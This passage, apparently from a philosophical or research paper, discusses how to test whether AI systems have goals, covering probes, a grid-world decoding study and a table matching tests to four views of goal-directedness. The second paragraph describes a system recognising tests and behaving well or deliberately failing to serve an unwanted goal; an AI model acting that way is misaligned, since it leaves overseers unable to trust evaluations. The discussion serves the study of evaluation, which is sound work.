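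They argue against probes on the grounds that different systems, or even a single system, can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and their probes did no better than chance at telling from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is a good reason not to expect a probe to work on networks in general. But a network that classifies data points has a task and doesn't obviously have a goal, and the grid-world researchers decoded the goal's position from the activity of one network while it was working.

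Tests are also harder to interpret when the system can recognise them. Arghal's group note that a system with an unwanted goal might behave well, or deliberately fail, when that would serve the goal. Disturbing its surroundings would then show how it behaves when it knows it is being tested, which may differ from how it behaves otherwise. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations, but the same problem would arise if the system recognised the simulation.

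The tests bear on the four views as follows.

| Test | What it can detect | Which view's criterion it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Disturb a suspected variable | Compensation that keeps the variable steady | Cybernetic (correction of error) and behavioural (persistence); also Frankfurt's, if the agent is what compensates |
| Block the system's measurements | Whether the compensation depends on feedback | Cybernetic; also Frankfurt's, where readiness to correct depends on monitoring |
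| Devalue the outcome | Whether the action depends on what the outcome is now worth | Causal (a present desire or intention produces the action) |
| Degrade the contingency | Whether the action depends on its leading to the outcome | Causal (a belief about the action's result helps to produce it) |
| Alter the surroundings | Whether the system reaches the same end by other routes | Behavioural (plasticity) |
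| Probe inner activity | Information about the goal or a plan | Causal, but only as evidence that a suitable inner state exists |
| Replace inner activity | Whether that inner state helps to produce the behaviour | Causal (the state must cause the movement, and in the right way) |
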